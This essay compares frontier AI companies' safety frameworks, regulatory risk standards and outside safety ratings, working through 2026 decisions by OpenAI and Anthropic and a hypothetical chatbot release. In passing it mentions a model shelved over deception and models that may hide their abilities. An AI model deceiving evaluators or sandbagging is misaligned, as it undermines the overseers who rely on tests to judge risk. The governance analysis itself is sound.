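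The signatories used "safe" in a slightly different sense from the frameworks, because they were judging a company rather than a model. A company could build a harmless model and still be unsafe in their sense if nobody could trust it to stop before building a dangerous one. Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause, which is relevant to that judgment. The charge does not show that any of Anthropic's current models is likely to cause a catastrophe, and METR had just agreed that the risk from the July models was low.

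Twelve days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

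This answered part of the statement's charge, whether or not Anthropic meant it as a reply. It was also a change from October, when Anthropic's filing, as Mowshowitz read it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), indicated that the company would not slow down alone. But in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research would continue in the meantime.

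That estimate is a strong objection if the purpose was to slow AI down, but a weaker one if the purpose was to finish security and alignment work before training a more capable model. Six weeks of extra preparation may be useful even if the danger arrives at almost the same time. If preparation was the purpose, Anthropic was keeping a safety margin. It did not explain how it knew that six weeks would be enough, but the words "at least" allow for more time.

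### Did the frameworks bind the companies?

The decisions differ in how much they owed to a written rule.

| Decision | What the written framework provided |
|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses Astra work that lacks the new controls | A duty to halt at Critical until it has specified safeguards |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks | No clear trigger, if the Hugging Face incident was the reason |
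| OpenAI releases Astra | Permission if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No threshold for deception |
| Anthropic declares its research threshold met | A numerical test, which Anthropic applies itself |
| Anthropic delays its next model | No duty from the threshold alone |

OpenAI's conduct on August 7 is the best evidence that a framework bound the company that wrote it. Although its test results were preliminary, OpenAI told the public within a day and slowed work on its most capable model, when it could easily have called the results inconclusive and carried on. It might have done some of this anyway after the Hugging Face incident, but without the framework it would have had no Critical category to put the model in, and nobody outside the company would have known what to ask about next.

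It is harder to say that OpenAI followed a rule when it released Astra. A rule binds a company only if some action by the company would clearly break it. OpenAI would have broken its rule on halting if it had carried on with Astra without specifying any safeguards, but it is hard to say what would have broken its rule on release. If Astra had refused 80% of the forbidden requests instead of 91.5%, OpenAI could not have determined from the framework whether to wait.

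Mowshowitz takes the frameworks seriously but no longer literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a harmless way, Mowshowitz expects the company to change the threshold or find a way around it. If a model is obviously risky, he expects the company to act even if the model has crossed no threshold. The second prediction fits GPT-6.1 Astra well. The first fits Anthropic less well than it might seem to, because the company reworded its threshold but declared it met a few months later.

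When a company judges each model case by case, people outside the company cannot predict its next decision from its last one. This approach does not always favour release, since it gave OpenAI a reason to hold back a model that its thresholds did not rule out. One possible defence of it is that nobody in April 2025 could have written a sensible pass mark for a model like Astra, and that competent regulators also judge each case on the evidence. Drug regulators do work this way, but they do not own the drugs they assess, whereas AI companies are judging their own models.

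The frameworks seem to have determined when each company had to assess whether a model was safe enough, and the companies then decided case by case. Mowshowitz thinks both companies have mostly made good release decisions so far, but wants a much higher bar for loosening a rule when a model is about to break it. A model that narrowly fails and that a company badly needs to sell would be a harder test. GPT-6.1 Astra may have come close to that, and OpenAI held it back although no published threshold required it to.

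## Do the definitions agree with one another?

A model can pass one set of safety rules and fail another, even if both require risk to be acceptable. The easiest way to check for such conflicts is to apply both sets to a hypothetical model.

Suppose a company wants to release a new chatbot to the public without publishing its weights. After evaluating the model, the company cannot rule out that it would help novices make a biological weapon if it had no safeguards. Outside experts have attacked the safeguards for months without finding a jailbreak that works on most dangerous questions. Several teams have estimated the yearly chance that somebody uses the released model, with its safeguards, to cause a catastrophe that kills thousands of people. Their estimates range from 0.01% to 1%. Anyone can already download a similar model that has no safeguards.

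### Six verdicts on one model

| Rules | May the company release it? | What decides the verdict | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Probably yes | No general way past the safeguards | What makes an argument "strong" |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Probably yes | No general way past the safeguards | How much risk may remain |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Probably yes | The unguarded model | What level of risk is acceptable |
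| EU Code of Practice | No verdict yet | The company's own criteria | The criteria and the size of the margin |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | No verdict yet | What society tolerates | Who decides for society |
| A limit of 0.1% a year | Probably no | The high estimates | How to combine estimates that disagree |

Anthropic has made one promise that closely fits this case, which is to keep its classifiers for known biological weapons "at least as robust as" the first ones it built for this purpose. Anyone with the test results could check this, and months of failed attacks suggest that the model would pass. The same evidence would supply most of the "strong argument" that Anthropic recommends. If the argument fell short, the policy would still allow the release, because Anthropic only expects to meet that standard. But Anthropic would have to publish its assessment of the absolute risk in its next Risk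 Report, and an estimate of 1% a year would be hard to call insignificant.

OpenAI would treat the model as having reached its High threshold, because it could not rule this out. It would then choose how to measure each safeguard and set a pass mark, or "efficacy threshold", for each one. OpenAI doesn't publish these pass marks in the framework, but a model that had resisted expert attack for months would probably do well. The Safety Advisory Group would still have to decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this phrase would suit any level of dangerous capability equally well, so it doesn't show how much stronger the safeguards must be for a more dangerous model. It also doesn't show what to do about the 1% estimate, so executives could cite the phrase to justify either approving or refusing the release.

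Google DeepMind would require a safety case, in which it could cite both the test results and the unguarded model. The unguarded model would probably matter more, because the company reasons that a release adds little risk if similar public models have few safeguards.

Changing one fact at a time shows how much the companies' reasons differ. If the experts found a reliable jailbreak, Anthropic and OpenAI would have a strong reason to fix it before release, while Google DeepMind could still argue that attackers gained little. If the unguarded model did not exist, Google DeepMind's case would be much weaker, but Anthropic's would hardly change. If every team agreed on 0.01%, the three companies would probably still approve the release, and the numerical limit would now allow it too.

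Under the EU Code, the company first has to write its own criteria. It might accept a model at this tier if outside experts fail to break the safeguards in three months, or only if every credible estimate is below 0.1%. Only the first criterion would allow the release. The company could comply with either, as long as it persuaded the AI Office that its criterion kept the risk acceptable.

Guide 51 requires a level of risk that society accepts, and no society has set one for AI models. A committee could borrow a level from another field. For the transport of dangerous substances, British regulators treat a 0.01% yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people as unacceptable. The model would fail by this standard even on the lowest estimate. But the British limit covers an activity with different benefits, so the committee would have to explain why it should apply to AI models.

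A fixed limit seems certain to give a clear verdict. Suppose a regulator allows a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe. The lowest estimate is ten times below the limit and the highest is ten times above it, so the regulator needs a rule for combining them. One option is to weight each estimate by the chance that it is right. Even if the regulator thought there was only a 1 in 10 chance that the highest estimate was right, and otherwise trusted the lowest, the result would be

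0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.01% = 0.109%

which is just over the limit. But the geometric mean, the midpoint on a scale where each step is a factor of ten, is exactly 0.1%. A regulator should choose the rule before seeing the estimates, or the choice of average will decide the case.

### Four tests of coherence

Rules can disagree without being defective, because people may reasonably accept different amounts of risk. But some verdicts would be hard to defend at any level of caution, and four tests can reveal them:

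1. Greater harm should not make a model count as safer.
2. Greater ignorance should not make a model count as safer.
3. A verdict should not change merely because someone else acts, unless it is a claim about the world and not about the model.
4. Many acceptable models should not add up to an unacceptable total.

In the table, "choice" means the rules fail the test for a reason their authors could defend, and "fault" means the failure works against the purpose of the rules.

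| Rules | Greater harm | Greater ignorance | Others' actions | Many models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Choice | Choice | Passes | Passes for its own models |
| OpenAI | Choice | Fault | Fault | Fault |
| Google DeepMind | Choice | Passes at critical thresholds | Choice | Fault |
| EU Code | Passes | Passes | Depends on the company's criteria | Fault |
| Guide 51 | Passes | Passes | Choice | Depends on the standard |
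| 0.1% limit for each model | Fault | Depends on how the regulator combines estimates | Passes | Fault |

### Greater harm

The numerical limit is weakest at accounting for the amount of harm. Suppose one model has a 0.2% yearly chance of causing an attack that kills 1,000 people, and another has a 0.05% yearly chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million. Only the first model breaks the 0.1% limit, even though it causes an average of 2 deaths a year and the second causes 5,000. The regulator could fix this by making the limit stricter for larger disasters, as Dutch nuclear regulators do.

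The three companies fail this test only because they leave out some kinds of harm. OpenAI closely tracks dangers that are immediate or impossible to remedy. A model that could help with a sudden attack on 3,000 people would therefore count, while one that might contribute to 30,000 deaths over ten years might not, if people could intervene. Anthropic and Google DeepMind leave out some or all cyberattacks. These exclusions are reasonable as long as the excluded harms really are easier to stop or get attention elsewhere. Even so, a model that has crossed no threshold is not necessarily less dangerous than one that has.

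### Greater ignorance

OpenAI handles some kinds of ignorance well. It treats a threshold as crossed unless it can rule that out, and if a model may be hiding its abilities, one option is to assume a conservative upper bound on them. OpenAI thus treats an untested model much as Möller, Hansson and Peterson treat a power station with an untried design.

OpenAI wants to show that its safeguards address "all plausible known vectors", meaning the known routes to severe harm. Under this standard, a team can gain an advantage by being less thorough. Suppose one team thinks of six routes by which a novice could get a weapon and finds safeguards for five. Another team thinks of only four of those five and has safeguards for all four. The first team has to keep working, while the second can say it has finished. A requirement to search for further routes, or to keep a margin for unknown ones, would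 remove this advantage.

OpenAI's requirement that a danger be measurable has a similar effect, because the company sets no threshold for a severe danger that nobody can test for. It still takes some precautions against such dangers. For example, it trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about nuclear weapons and checks how well they do. But losing a good test should not reduce the formal precautions against a danger. OpenAI could set a precautionary threshold based on related abilities until it has a better test.

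The less Anthropic knows about its rivals, the less its two promises to delay restrict it, and it admits that "in many cases" it will not have enough information to know whether they apply. Anthropic chose this approach because it does not want to stop work merely because its rivals might be careful. A lack of knowledge about its own models counts against it instead, because a company that knows little about a model will struggle to make a strong argument about it.

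The same applies to Google DeepMind's safety cases. The EU Code requires the margin to allow for what the tests may have missed, so the margin should be wider when less is known. Guide 51's formal definition passes, but its informal explanation does not, because it mentions only "recognized hazards".

A numerical limit on risk is hard to apply when credible estimates differ. Suppose a regulator allows any model for which at least one credible estimate of its risk is below 0.1%. A model with estimates from 0.2% to 1% would fail. If a new team then said it had no idea and gave a range from 0.001% to 10%, the model would pass because of that team's uncertainty. Requiring every credible estimate to be below the limit would prevent this, but one very pessimistic team could then block any release.

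### Other people's actions

Google DeepMind might refuse to release its own model the day before the unguarded model appears, then approve it with the same safeguards the day after. That is reasonable if the claim is that the release will add little to the danger in the world, because the unguarded model is already available. It would be wrong to claim that Google DeepMind's model had itself become safer.

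Other people can also change how dangerous the model itself is. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, attackers can get more help from the model, so every set of rules should allow its verdict on whether a model is safe to change.

Google DeepMind's failure is deliberate, since it chooses to ask how much releasing its model would add to the likelihood of harm. OpenAI's failure is harder to excuse. Its Safety Advisory Group can take rivals' models into account, without announcing it, when judging whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase most readers would take as a claim about OpenAI's model. OpenAI could fix this by publishing one judgment that ignores rivals' models and another that includes them.

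Anthropic passes because it must report the absolute risk even when it relies on a comparison with its rivals. A rival's action can also raise Anthropic's standards. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, though it may not delay a model to do so. Similarly, a committee that follows Guide 51 should review its limit when new technology makes a lower risk affordable. New cars without airbags were normal in 1970. Few people would now call such a new car acceptably safe, although the design has not become more dangerous.

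### Many models

Rules that apply to one model at a time can allow fifty small risks that total about 5%. OpenAI judges safeguards for "a given deployment", Google DeepMind judges each release, and a company under the EU Code applies its criteria to each model. Ignoring the total is a fault, because each company knows how many models it has released and could add up the risks. The 0.1% limit has the same fault unless the regulator applies it to a company's yearly total.

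Anthropic comes closest to passing. Its Risk Reports cover all its publicly released models and must assess their overall risk. But the policy sets no limit on overall risk, so Anthropic could report that this risk was rising and still comply.

No company can control the industry's total risk, which only a government or an agreement among developers could limit. Anthropic at least addresses the right quantity when it recommends keeping that total low.

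### How outsiders rate the developers

Several organisations have compared the frameworks, mostly by checking whether they contain the features of good risk management. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The summer 2026 edition grades nine companies from A+ to F on 37 indicators in six areas. The table gives the overall grades and the grades for two of the six areas.

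| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

In the Future of Life Institute's grading, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all scored at least a full grade higher on safety frameworks than on existential safety. A company can evidently write a fairly good framework without persuading reviewers that it is prepared for the worst outcomes. The institute also concluded that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority for decisions.

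eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that these grades do not measure how safe any particular model is, and suggests using the index to compare how companies are run. Companies with better grades aren't necessarily stricter about releasing models, since the top three would probably all release the invented model. The evidence for the grades ends on June 3, 2026, before OpenAI paused work on Astra and Anthropic published its August Risk Report.

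Developers contribute to these ratings and sometimes dispute them. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five leading companies had taken part in the survey for the previous edition. After an earlier edition, in July 2025, Google DeepMind objected that the ratings left out some of its safety work. That is a fair reply to a low overall grade, but a weaker one to criticism of its framework, because that is where the company makes its commitments. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework's current version, welcomes the new lower thresholds and stronger security but finds the governance section thin and the framework too dependent on internal judgment.

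Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the index's reviewers thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic had already answered this kind of criticism in February, in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. He also conceded that it was "easy to get the impression" that the company was binding itself. An index that grades the text of a policy can't easily measure how much a company will give up to keep it.

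*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the French nonprofit SaferAI, compared the frameworks with risk management in other dangerous industries. It used a stricter scale, on which scores ran from 8% to 35%. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic's framework a B-, but it used a different scale and graded a different version of the policy. Both organizations concluded that the frameworks need numerical limits, which would also have settled more of the verdicts on the invented model.

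### Does OpenAI guarantee anything?

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined what the framework lets OpenAI's chief executive, its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee do, rather than scoring it. Using a method from research on how objects shape people's behaviour, they classified each provision by whether it demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or merely allows an action. People can work around a request but not a demand.

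Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework requests some testing in only three of the 24 categories in a database of AI risks, and requires testing in none. The other categories include unfair discrimination and poor-quality jobs, which a framework for sudden mass harm does not need to cover. Coggins and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenAI tests for bias, false statements and deception outside the framework. Their stronger examples are autonomous weapons and powerful explosives, which could kill many people but which the framework does not single out for testing.

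Their second finding is that OpenAI "encourages" the release of models with Medium capabilities for severe harm. The 2023 framework had four levels, and OpenAI later dropped Low and Medium because they had not affected its decisions in practice. It had released its o1 model with a Medium rating for biological and chemical risks. "Allows" would be more accurate than "encourages", since removing a label gives nobody a new reason to release a model. Mowshowitz notes that people had already agreed that releasing Medium models was acceptable, but he regrets the loss of the label because it helped readers see how close a model was to being dangerous.

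In their third and most serious finding, Coggins and colleagues argue that OpenAI's chief executive can release even more dangerous models, especially if other developers do so. The framework does not simply permit this, because it forbids releasing a High model without sufficient safeguards and sets conditions on responding to rivals. But the chief executive appoints the Safety Advisory Group, may reject its advice, and may decide without its participation. OpenAI explains that the group has no power to "filibuster". The chief executive therefore has to follow the rule but also decides whether the company has satisfied it, unless the board intervenes.

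Coggins and colleagues doubt that the board would do so, for two reasons. The first is that the board tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and failed. The second, that Altman helps to lead the board's safety committee, is out of date. They rely on the 2024 announcement that created the committee, but Altman left it in September of that year.

The study's main conclusion, that OpenAI guarantees nothing, depends heavily on its method. Coggins and colleagues deny that the framework can demand anything partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no company's voluntary policy could demand anything, including Anthropic's, under which two executives make the final decision. The study therefore shows that "we will" is not a guarantee when nobody outside the company can enforce it, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's framework is weaker than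 its rivals'.

California's law now allows the state to fine large developers that fail to follow their published frameworks, which gives some of OpenAI's promises more force. But OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose, not the Preparedness Framework that Coggins and colleagues studied. In the designated framework, OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" unless it adds enough safeguards. To prove a breach of this promise, the state would have to show that the risk exceeded a level OpenAI has never specified. It could much more easily prove that the company had skipped a required step, such as documenting why it thought the risk was acceptable.
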